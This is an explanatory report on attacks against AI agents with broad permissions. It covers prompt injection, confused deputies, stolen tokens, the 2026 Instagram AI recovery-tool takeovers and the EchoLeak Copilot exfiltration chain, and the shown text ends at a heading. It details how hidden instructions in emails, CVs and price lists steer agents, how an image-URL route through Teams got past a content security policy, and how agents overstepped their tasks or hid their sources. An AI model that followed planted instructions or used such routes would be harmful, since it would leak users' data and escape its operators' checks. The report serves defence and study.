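# Security threats to AI systems with system-wide access: espionage, sabotage and fraud against online platforms

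## How AI systems come to hold broad permissions, and how attackers can use them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending messages, changing records, buying things and deleting files. Companies that run online platforms use agents to answer customers, sort mail, write software and manage accounts, and give them permissions for that work. Some agents have only the permissions one task needs, while others have system-wide access, meaning permissions that reach many users' data or many of the platform's services. An attacker who can steer such an agent, or steal the credentials it works with, can use those permissions.

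Criminals also use AI in their own attacks, for instance to write malware or look for weak points in other people's systems. That is a separate problem, because the AI works for the attacker from the start. Agents that overstep their instructions with no attacker involved are also a separate problem, even where the damage looks the same.

### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software turns it into an agent by sending it a description of the available tools, checking its output for a request to use one, running the tool, and feeding the result back for another round. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop of repeated tool calls on a person's behalf. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent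 emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. That takes a search, some retrieval and a write to local storage, none of which the user spells out.

AI systems often use tools that belong to other companies. They connect to these outside services, such as mail, file storage or a customer database, through links called connectors. Many connectors follow an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a consistent way to find and use tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the company's directory lists over 950 MCP servers (the programs at the service's end of the link), and millions of people use them daily.

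An agent usually proves that it is allowed to use an outside service with an access token, a digital key that lets one service act in another without a password. These tokens are often issued under the OAuth standard. Each token carries scopes, which list what its holder may do, such as read mail but not send it. A token is also tied to an identity. Under a delegated identity, the agent acts for one user and should be able to do only what that user can. A service account belongs to the program itself, and its permissions stay the same no matter who makes the request.

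Service accounts are the quicker way to give an AI system system-wide access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an assistant that helps developers across a whole company and works under the company's own credentials. A developer who has no access to a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch a file from it, and the assistant can do so. Tokens that carry only the asking user's rights ("on-behalf-of" tokens) would prevent this. But they require more infrastructure to manage and complicate work when their scopes are too narrow, which partly explains why a company might not use them.

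Delegated access can also grow. The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) tells agent software to request only the scopes it needs, but notes that general-purpose software typically can't judge which those are. If the server gives no guidance, the software requests every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to be short. If a task later needs more scopes, the software requests them, and under the July 2026 revision, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, it should keep those it had already requested. Each rule makes sense, since an agent that lost its permissions halfway through a job couldn't finish it, but together the rules tend to increase access. Anthropic also advertises that administrators can set up a connector once for a whole organisation, after which employees inherit access through their existing groups at first login without configuring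 anything.

An agent can hold permissions that nobody granted it. Goel models an agent as a model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the privileges available there. The environment often holds passwords and keys intended for other purposes, and any command the agent runs can access them. Goel calls this ambient authority. An agent may also be able to act outside its own environment. For example, a coding agent in a tightly restricted container can still start the company's automated release process, which runs with the credentials for the live product.

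Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its present task needs, is hard to apply to AI agents. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's task exists only once somebody types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should be permitted only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user's next message asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.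 NIST's project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows that the work is still at the stage of soliciting comments, while companies are already giving agents access.

### One request, step by step

An imaginary online marketplace has a support assistant. A buyer writes that she has moved, gives her new address, and asks for her order to go there.

1. The buyer signs in, and the marketplace checks her password or existing session. This check establishes who is typing.
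2. The assistant's software assembles one long text for the model: the marketplace's own instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the new message. No permission check happens here.
3. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool for changing delivery addresses and fills in the order number and the address. The marketplace may have told the model when to use this tool, but the output is still a prediction.
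4. The software around the model picks up the tool call. A permission check can happen at this point. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, describe an "action controller" that breaks a plan into concrete operations and verifies that each is legitimate before it runs. How strict it is, and whether it exists, depends on who built the agent.
5. The software sends the request to the order service together with an access token. Under MCP's authorisation rules every single request must carry the token, and the server must confirm that the token is valid, has not expired and was meant for this server. If the scopes fall short, the server should refuse and list the ones missing. (Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can also do none of this.)
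6. The order service writes the new address to the database under its own database account. The database checks that this account may change the table of orders. It typically has no idea that the buyer exists.
7. The result goes back to the model, which composes a reply or makes another call.

None of those seven steps, as described, checks that the order belongs to this buyer. With a delegated token, the order service can compare the token's user with the order's owner. With a service account, the token is identical for every buyer, so a developer has to remember to add an ownership check, either at step 4 or in the order service. A marketplace might instead instruct the model to change only the signed-in customer's orders. That will work nearly all the time, but it is a poor substitute for a check in code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a gatekeeper that correctly refuses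 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for attackers to find, and attackers can keep trying.

Even carefully coded checks at steps 4 to 6 can't establish that the buyer wanted the change, only that the agent is allowed to make it for that buyer. If some other text in the prompt caused the tool call, the order service receives exactly the same request as it would if the buyer had asked for the change.

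### Manipulation

In the first of the two routes of attack, the attacker's text steers the system and the system's own permissions do the rest. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it straight into the chat. It is indirect when the text sits in content the system reads, such as an email or web page, and then the attacker needs no access to the agent whatever. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the tool to approve him. (The author is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and signs with an initial.)

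The older attack in that title exploits programs that paste user input directly into database commands. Suppose a website looks up orders by inserting whatever name a visitor types into such a command. A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which marks the parts of the command that are values. The database engine then never interprets a value as an instruction, whatever characters it contains.

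A language model has no equivalent of the marked value. The marketplace's rules, the buyer's message and the contents of a web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around the untrusted part or training the model to give their own instructions priority. But David C argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. This is a practitioner's judgement about present models, not a proof, but it fits the record so far.

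Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that he coined the term "prompt injection" and modelled it on SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees on the mechanism but objects that people who spent years on web security hear "injection" and assume that a standard repair exists. Willison's concern is that many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something its maker forbids, and conclude that the worst outcome is embarrassment for the maker. For an agent with tools, the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, which is how David C measures it.

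Developers probably could not train models to ignore every instruction that turns up in content without losing much of what makes agents useful. A tool's documentation is text from outside, and an agent has to change its behaviour in response to it to learn to use the tool. Similarly, an agent asked to summarise issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly read that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such behaviour from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers face a similar difficulty with scripts that pages load from elsewhere, and they manage it because they can identify each script's source and confine the script. Current agents mostly lack reliable information about an instruction's source, and their means of confining its effects are weak.

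In a small test for his paper, Goel built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and ran it ten times on a task in which a file contained injected instructions. With no defences in place, the agent followed them in nine runs. In another scenario, it used the command line in four of ten runs for a job that its file tools could do. Ten runs of one model, in scenarios he designed to bring out the risk, are very weak evidence of rates in commercial products, but they show that an agent can misuse its permissions while all the software around it works as designed.

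### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, which also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

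Hardy then looks for the faulty line of code and finds none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, and it became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated reason. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the person using it and is tricked into using them for that person.

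The engineers first added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer provides a capability for his own output file, and the company provides one for the statistics file. Nobody can misuse the compiler by supplying a file name, because a name alone doesn't grant access.

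Goel's company-wide assistant has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler, because a user with fewer rights than the program can act with the program's rights. Tokens limited to the user's own rights handle that case well. They help much less against indirect injection, where the victim is the person whose rights the agent misuses. If an agent reads its owner's mail with her own token and a stranger's email steers it, the stranger can use her permissions even though the token and its scopes are correct. Hardy's compiler also had fixed code, which an engineer could rewrite to use the right capability in the right place. In an agent, the model that chooses which permission to use for which purpose has just processed the attacker's text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting the damage rather than hoping for a fix.

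### Unauthorised access

The other route of attack bypasses the model. The attacker takes the system's credentials, or exploits a flaw in the software around it, and sends requests directly.

Tokens are attractive to steal because a thief needs little else to gain access. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that tokens can leak from the agent's software, which stores them, or from the server, which may cache or log them. Requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them, so the specification recommends tokens that expire quickly. But agents that work for hours or days need refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire, and the July 2026 revision documents how to request them. Company software has long used refresh tokens, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, though agents may well make them more common.

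An attacker's access with a stolen token depends on the token's scopes and on how services validate it. The specification requires servers to reject any token issued for a different server. If a server skips this check, an attacker may be able to use a token stolen from a minor service to access an important one.

Flaws in the surrounding software are more varied. The specification describes one involving the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The server may fetch a web address supplied by an unfamiliar client to learn who the client is. A malicious client can supply the address of an internal administration page that the server can reach but outsiders can't. This is another confused deputy problem, although it doesn't involve a language model.

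The two routes can combine in one attack. In one of Goel's illustrations, a coding agent has command-line access in an environment that also contains keys, and an attacker plants instructions in a project's introductory file. The agent runs the suggested commands, which send the keys to an outside address. The attacker then no longer needs the agent and can use the keys for lateral movement, which means using one compromised account or agent to reach others. To recover, a company has to both repair the agent and replace the keys, because the stolen keys work until they are replaced and an unrepaired agent could leak the new ones.

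### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination of three capabilities in an AI agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent exfiltrate the private data, meaning send it to a place the attacker controls. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft. Checking for all three is simple enough for people who assemble their own agents from other companies' connectors.

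Avoiding the combination is hard. An agent that can load an image from a web address, or merely show the user a link to click, can leak stolen data in the address itself, even if it has no tool for sending messages. A single connector may also supply all three capabilities. Willison cites a flaw that researchers had found in GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may write, read private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them. He lists well over a dozen such findings in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others between 2023 and 2025. These reports describe what attackers could do and include no claim that anyone lost data. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the models just as likely to follow planted instructions.

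The trifecta is a test for vulnerability to data theft. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete files or issue refunds, so passing Willison's test doesn't make an agent safe in general.

### Espionage, sabotage and fraud

What an attacker can do with an agent depends on the permissions behind it, and the harms sort themselves accordingly.

Espionage is the covert taking of information by anyone, for any purpose, so it includes spying by a competitor as well as by an intelligence service. It requires read access and a way to get the information out. For example, a seller on the imaginary marketplace hides instructions in a product description. An assistant that helps the marketplace's staff compare listings reads the description, looks up a rival's sales figures, and includes them in a routine message to the seller. The rival's data is still in place, and quite possibly nobody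 notices that it was copied.

To commit sabotage, which is deliberate damage to data, software or service, an attacker needs write or delete access. Suppose the marketplace has another agent that updates the catalogue from suppliers' price lists. Someone submits a price list containing a hidden instruction, and the agent deletes four thousand listings on the evening before a holiday sale. A recent backup would let the marketplace restore the listings, but blocking outgoing traffic would not have helped because no data left the system.

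Fraud means gaining something by deceiving a platform or its users, and it requires authority over accounts and money. For example, a man could write to the marketplace's support assistant, claim to be a seller who has lost access to her old mailbox, and ask it to put a new email address on her account. If the assistant can do that, and nothing outside the model checks his story, he can then reset the password and direct her next payout to himself. This requires only one small database write, far less than the saboteur's changes. Permissions that allow espionage can also allow fraud. An agent that can only read and forward its owner's mail can forward her password-reset messages, which give access to her other accounts. The Instagram account takeovers of 2026 were similar to the seller's case, with attackers getting in through the platform's own AI support tool.

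## Instagram's AI support tool, 2026: fraud by account takeover

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI tool that Meta, Instagram's owner, had built for people who could no longer log in. They asked the tool to reset an account's password, gave their own email address, and received the reset link. Some attackers offered stolen usernames for sale, and others posted propaganda in the account owners' names.

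Most of the reliable information about the failure comes from letters Meta sent to state attorneys general on 5 June 2026. The letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), is short but fairly specific about the cause.

### The missing check

Meta calls the tool High Touch Support. People who couldn't get into an account could ask it in a chat to email them a password-reset link. Anyone who opens such a link can choose a new password, so the link gives the same access as the password.

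The arrangement's safety therefore depends on where the link goes. According to Meta, the system "did not properly verify" that the requester's email address matched the one on the account. It should have rejected an unfamiliar address, but it sent the link there. The attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from the owner's phone.

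Pro-Iranian hackers posted a video on the messaging service Telegram that shows a slightly different sequence. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account, and the assistant sent a one-time code to that address before it allowed a reset. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that the news site TechCrunch checked the attacker's mailbox, which was visible in the video, and confirmed that the code had arrived. The code only proves that the person in the chat can read mail sent to the address he gave, so an attacker who gives his own address will always pass.

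The clean-up depends on which description is correct. If the tool only sent a link to the attacker's address, cancelling the link is enough. If it also added the address to the account, the attacker could request another reset later through the normal process. Meta doesn't mention added addresses in its letter, but it put every potentially affected account behind a mandatory security checkpoint, which should cover both possibilities.

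The attackers also used connections that appeared to come from the victim's area. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* infers from this that the assistant used location to decide whom to help. If so, it relied on a signal that attackers can easily fake. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, claims that when Instagram demanded a selfie video, attackers generated one from the victim's public photos. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* brought that claim to a wider audience, but Meta's letter does not confirm it.

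A recovery tool is harder to secure than the marketplace assistant described earlier. The marketplace buyer had signed in, so a token could carry her identity. People who use a recovery tool haven't signed in, so there is no identity for a token to carry, and the tool has to act with the platform's own authority. Limiting the tool to what the user may do doesn't help until the user's identity has been established. Recovery is supposed to establish it, and comparing the email addresses was the step that would have done so.

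### From rollout to shutdown

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced on 4 December 2025 that the company was testing an AI support assistant, at first only on Facebook, and promised faster account recovery. On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) began a worldwide rollout. The assistant could now take actions such as resetting passwords on Facebook, and would be able to do so on Instagram "in the future". Meta said in the same post that it had already started offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, in select cases in the United States and Canada. High Touch Support was probably part of this early offering. Meta doesn't state the connection in its letter, and the press mostly treats the two as one product.

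In the March post, Meta also presented AI as a defence against account takeover. It described a system that had stopped a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Some of the attacks through the support tool would have shown much the same signs, except that the attackers had disguised their location.

Hackers seem to have found the flaw almost at once. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, attributes the early date to Telegram messages that 404 Media reviewed, and The CyberSec Guru puts the first mention in late March. In its filing with Maine's attorney general, Meta dated the start of the misuse to about 17 April. Both dates could be right, since hackers may have discussed the method for weeks before using it much, but Meta may also have missed the earliest cases. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram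 accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a version of the *New York Times* story, puts the discovery in May in its text and in March in a picture caption. GigaLaw's summary of the story, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, gives March.

Meta writes that it discovered the exploitation on Sunday 31 May and disabled the tool the same day, a little over six weeks after the first misuse in its records. The Decoder reports instead that the wave of prominent takeovers began on Friday 29 May and that Meta shipped an emergency fix that evening. The later date has better support, because it comes from a company lawyer's signed letter to a public official and Meta had little to gain by moving it two days. Krebs on Security, citing The CyberSec Guru, says only that the emergency patch came "over the weekend". It also reports that word of the method began to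 spread on several Telegram channels on 31 May, and hackers would have had little reason to share the method if it had stopped working on Friday. Meta may still have made a partial repair that Friday that its lawyers didn't count as discovery.

The public learned of the attacks on Monday 1 June, when 404 Media published *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* and Meta's spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company had resolved the issue. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeated an allegation by users of one channel that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the app and left the server behind it open. If so, attackers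 could still have used software to send requests to the server without the button.

Nobody has confirmed that allegation, and Meta says it removed the vulnerable code path and cancelled all outstanding reset links. Some of the Tuesday reports may have been false alarms, because Meta was by then sending its own password-reset notices, which closely resemble the first sign of a takeover. Others may have involved a different flaw. The CyberSec Guru described a second method that went through Facebook's recovery process and was still open when The Decoder wrote about it.

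### How many accounts

Stone at first declined to say how many accounts the attackers had taken. Meta disclosed the number in a notice it filed in Maine on the evening of Friday 5 June. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, first reported that the notice covered 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. The letter to Nebraska covers another 37 of the 20,225.

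According to SecurityWeek, the 20,225 figure counts users who had a password reset through the tool, lacked 2FA, and had an account that someone unauthorised had probably entered. Meta calls the total an upper bound because some of those users may have used the tool to recover their own accounts. Several press reports instead presented it as a minimum, writing "at least 20,225".

Isaac and Tan saw internal Meta documents that give a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts. According to the documents, the attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The smaller figures are consistent with Meta's notice. The other 14,000 or so may be accounts where the attackers reset the password but never got in, for example because 2FA blocked the login. GigaLaw's headline fits this reading, since it gives 34,000 as the number of accounts whose passwords the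 hackers changed. Neither Meta nor the *Times* explains the gap, so this is only the most likely explanation.

Strangers may have gained access to about 20,000 people's accounts, including their private messages, contact details, dates of birth and links to other services. Perhaps 14,000 more people had the lesser problem of a password change they hadn't made. The 3,500 changed usernames are the strongest evidence of theft, because an owner recovering their own account would have no reason to change its username.

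Meta says it does not know what personal information, if any, the attackers looked at. The access would have been enough for espionage, and the linked services could have let the attackers move laterally into other accounts, but there is no public evidence of either. Stone called a claim that the attackers had exposed world leaders' private messages "totally false", according to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'*.

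### Short names and famous accounts

Much of the stolen accounts' value was in their usernames. Instagram's earliest users took the short and simple ones, such as common first names and names of countries, and collectors now pay for these "OG" handles on a grey market. The Decoder reports that a single handle can sell for six figures and that two of those taken in these attacks had a combined market value of over a million dollars. The hackers claimed that the names they had hijacked were worth over half a million dollars. These figures are asking prices and the hackers' own claims, and nobody has published a record of completed sales.

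Thieves used to need more skill to steal a handle. They had to trick the owner into giving up a password, break into the owner's email, or bribe someone at a phone company to move the owner's number to another SIM card. With the support tool, they needed only a chat. A thief can also sell a handle in minutes, while disputes over stolen accounts go to a manual review that takes days. Some victims said they couldn't reach a human. One said they spent six hours trying, during which the AI support system gave them four broken links, according to CPO Magazine.

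Other attackers used the accounts they took over to reach an audience. They posted pro-Iranian content on the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and on the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics chain Sephora and the home-security company SimpliSafe were also reportedly among the victims.

Hackers said they took over the Obama account through the support tool. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the account but disputed that it happened through the tool, The Next Web reported. GigaLaw's summary of the story counts the account among the 34,000 in Meta's internal documents. In Isaac and Tan's version, the sentence about the documents names SimpliSafe and the Space Force official but not Obama, although the article opens with his account.

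### Whether two-factor authentication held

Engadget reported that, according to researchers, the attack worked even on accounts with 2FA, and The Decoder wrote that the attackers had bypassed it entirely. Tangermann suggested that the attackers could complete the second step themselves once they had changed the email address. But Meta's December 2025 post describes 2FA as using a code from the owner's phone or from an authenticator app, and changing the email address wouldn't redirect either of those.

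The stronger evidence suggests that 2FA held. Meta says so in its letter, where a false statement could have legal consequences. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on every account with a second factor, and people showing off an exploit don't usually understate what it can do. Early observers may have mistaken the one-time code in the video for a second factor.

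Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, reported losing a secondary account with a four-letter name to an attacker despite 2FA. Someone also changed the password on Wong's main account. That is what one would expect if an attacker completed a reset but couldn't get past the second factor. The loss of the secondary account is harder to explain and may have involved another method. Meta's total of 20,225 includes only accounts without 2FA, so it doesn't show whether attackers also entered accounts that had it.

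### A bug, a prompt injection or a confused deputy?

Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames "a separate code path" that failed to compare the email addresses. Stone told the *Times* that some back-end checks had failed but that this "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". The CyberSec Guru, whose analysis The Decoder adopts, calls the incident a textbook confused deputy, the same flaw as in Hardy's compiler. The Decoder also calls it a prompt injection, arguing that a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction.

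If Meta's description is correct, the attack would have worked without a language model. A plain web form with boxes for a username and an email address, connected to the same code, would also have sent reset links to attackers. A model immune to every trick would not have prevented the attack either, because passing on an email address that a user has typed is part of its normal function.

The messages that reporters saw count against calling the attack prompt injection, because they were polite, ordinary requests to link an address, with nothing in them to override the model's instructions. The label would be fair if Meta had told the model to confirm who owned the account and the attackers had got it to skip that step. Chat logs in which the assistant first refused and then complied would be good evidence of that, but no such logs are public. The second method that The CyberSec Guru described,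 through Facebook, sounds more like prompt injection. According to that unconfirmed report, attackers got the assistant to enter a pretended "development mode" and then gave it made-up evidence that their account was compromised.

The term "confused deputy" fits the case well and is compatible with Meta's explanation. The attacker could trigger a reset only on his own account, but the tool could trigger one on any account, and the software between them did not check whether he had the account owner's authority.

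Meta also makes the tool look better than the facts justify. It opens the letter by attributing the incident to a vulnerability "in an Instagram account recovery support tool", but a few lines later says the tool itself worked properly. Both statements can be true only if "the tool" means the whole recovery system in the first and the chat component in the second. It is reasonable for engineers to locate a bug precisely, but someone at Meta decided to let a chat open to anyone trigger password resets. Apparently nobody made sure that the code behind it refused a stranger's address.

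Attackers trick human support staff into handing over accounts too, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, pointed out to Krebs on Security. The Next Web assumes that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity first, which gives human agents too much credit. Software differs mainly in that the same trick is easier to repeat. An attacker who fools one employee has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, whereas a gap in code is the same for everybody at every hour. Repeating the trick may also be quick, since Meta advertised that its assistant typically responds in under five seconds.

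### What each explanation implies for the repair

If the cause was a bug, Meta can restore the check that compares email addresses and turn the tool back on with the same powers, which is roughly its plan. In the letter, Meta promises to check email addresses against existing account information before any reset begins, and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms.

If the cause was manipulation of the model, repairing a bug is not enough, because attackers will look for other actions they can persuade the model to take. The Decoder's article therefore calls for a fixed check before any step that can't be undone, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified. Better training or a filter on suspicious messages would be weaker, because it would make manipulation succeed less often but would not prevent a bug of the kind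 Meta describes.

A fixed check outside the conversation would have stopped this attack under either explanation. In the simplest version, ordinary code sends the reset link to the email address on file and ignores any address given in the chat. This would have removed the bug, and even attackers with full control of the model could have used a reset only to send unwanted emails to the rightful owners.

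The phrase "separate code path" suggests that Instagram's ordinary reset process did compare addresses and that the AI tool's route bypassed the comparison. A check at the point where the system issues the reset link would cover every route. If developers instead put the check at each entry point, they have to remember it whenever they add another. Meta writes of fixing the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point", which sounds like the second, more fragile approach, though a legal letter may not describe the design precisely.

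Some people need help because they have lost access to their old mailbox, and sending the link only to that mailbox would lock them out for good. They need another way to prove that the account is theirs, one that a stranger can't fake or copy from a public profile, which makes both location and selfies doubtful. A delay would also help, with a warning sent to the old address so that the real owner can object. These safeguards would slow down recovery, which Meta was trying to speed up.

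Meta says that the success rate of hacked-account recovery in the United States and Canada rose by more than 30% in relative terms in 2025, which suggests some benefit from its automation. The size of the improvement is unclear without the starting rate, since a rise from 10% to 14% would fit the claim. Meta also published the figure in December 2025, when it was only testing the assistant, so it doesn't show what the assistant achieved after the March rollout.

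### What the law brought out, and what followed

The official numbers exist because of breach-notification laws. US states require companies to tell residents when outsiders may have obtained certain personal information, and many also require a report to the attorney general. The states were concerned with whether strangers had gained access to people's information, which they probably had through the accounts. Meta had argued publicly that this was no data breach because nobody had broken into its systems. Within five days of Stone's first statement, it had to report the cause and the number of affected users in writing. The Nebraska letter gives only that state's 37 users, but Maine's public listing revealed the total and the starting date of 17 April.

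To comply with the law, Meta counted the people whose information was at risk. That count left out people who only had a password reset, and the letter doesn't give the number of stolen usernames. The public knows about the 34,000 affected accounts and the 3,500 changed names because someone showed internal documents to reporters.

According to Isaac and Tan, the same documents show that Meta kept all its products running and paused only one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". This is consistent with Meta's statement to Nebraska that it had disabled the tool if the paused experiment was the part of High Touch Support that people reached from Instagram's login screen. In the week after the attacks became public, Meta also introduced an AI agent that businesses can use to book appointments and complete transactions with customers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

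There appears to be no lawsuit over these takeovers yet, and no regulator seems to have announced a penalty for them. An earlier suit, Isgur v. Meta, was filed in September 2024 over hacked accounts. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Meta does nothing for users who lose their accounts to hackers, because it gutted its customer-support team in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. It cites a letter in which state attorneys general complained to Meta about a steep rise in account takeovers. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and they predate the AI tool, but they help explain why Meta wanted to automate account recovery. Meta laid off over 8,000 more people shortly before the 2026 attacks, according to Android Authority. Several outlets linked those layoffs to the flaw but did not show that staffing contributed to the missing check.

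Meta does not seem to have announced a relaunch of High Touch Support, but its product page for the AI support assistant still lists help with account access for logged-out users in select cases in the United States and Canada. Meta promises there to reset passwords "securely" and doesn't mention the incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the repaired tool is back in use under the assistant's name.

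## Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak: espionage by email

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal confidential data by email. A single email to an employee could make Copilot pass the data to the sender, even if the employee didn't open the email or click on anything. The attacker needed no access to Copilot, whereas the people who took over Instagram accounts had to chat with Meta's tool. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it by the time Aim published its findings in June, and says that it affected no customers.

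### How Copilot finds its answers

Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Its language model was not trained on a given company's contracts or mail, so Copilot looks up relevant material each time somebody asks a question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

According to Microsoft's documentation, when an employee types a question, Copilot searches the company's data through a common gateway, Microsoft Graph, and adds what it finds to the question. The model then receives the combined text and writes an answer, which Copilot displays in the program the employee is using. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Aim's own account of the flaw, that the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites.

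If an employee asks Copilot when the contract with a supplier runs out, the search might return the contract, a chat in which two managers discuss the price they would accept, and a few emails. The model reads all of it as one text.

Copilot works under a delegated identity, so it can retrieve only what the employee using it may open. That includes everything in her mailbox, even email from strangers. The permission check tests only whether she may read an item, regardless of who wrote it. Anyone who knows her email address can therefore add text to the material Copilot uses for its answers.

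The stranger's email still has to come up in a search. Many retrieval systems represent each passage as a point in a space of meanings and pick the passages closest to the question. Microsoft hasn't published the details of Copilot's search, but Aim's researchers assumed that it worked roughly like this. An email on one subject would then be retrieved only for questions near that subject. In their test, Copilot retrieved a single long email about many office topics when asked various questions, so an attacker would not have to guess what the employee was going to ask.

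### The chain

The attack begins when the email arrives. Microsoft's filter, meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model, did not stop this one. The email then sits in the mailbox, possibly for days.

Later the employee asks Copilot something unrelated, and the search retrieves part of the email along with her company's documents. The email contains an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the surrounding text, and the model follows it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot is again a confused deputy, although here it has the same rights as the employee and misuses them for the stranger.

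Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers used the way web pages load images to get the data out. A page usually contains only the addresses of its images, and the browser fetches each image as soon as it displays the page. An address can carry extra text after the name of the server. If the model's answer includes an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains a secret, the browser sends the secret to that server when it requests the image. The server only has to log the request, so the image doesn't need to exist.

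Microsoft had foreseen this and had two protections in place. Copilot removed external links and images from its answers, but its filter missed some valid ways of writing them. The page displaying the answers also had a content security policy, which listed the domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any external address it received was. The browser could therefore request the image through Teams without violating the policy, and Teams sent the secret to the attacker's server as part of its own request.

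The researchers reached this version in stages. Their first version produced a link that the employee had to click. The next loaded an image through SharePoint, but only if she had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. With the Teams service, the attack no longer needed her help.

She would also have had trouble noticing anything. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email could include an instruction to leave that email out of the citations. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, the failed picture would have looked like an ordinary broken image.

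EchoLeak is a zero-click attack in the sense that the victim doesn't have to do anything with the attacker's message, but she does have to use Copilot. In Ravia's more technical account, the attack starts when the user asks Copilot a question, although Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives the impression that Copilot read incoming mail in the background and acted on it. The question also limited what could leak. The attacker could get the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company, so a question about a sensitive subject, such as a planned merger, would presumably have exposed more than a routine one.

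### Five months to a repair

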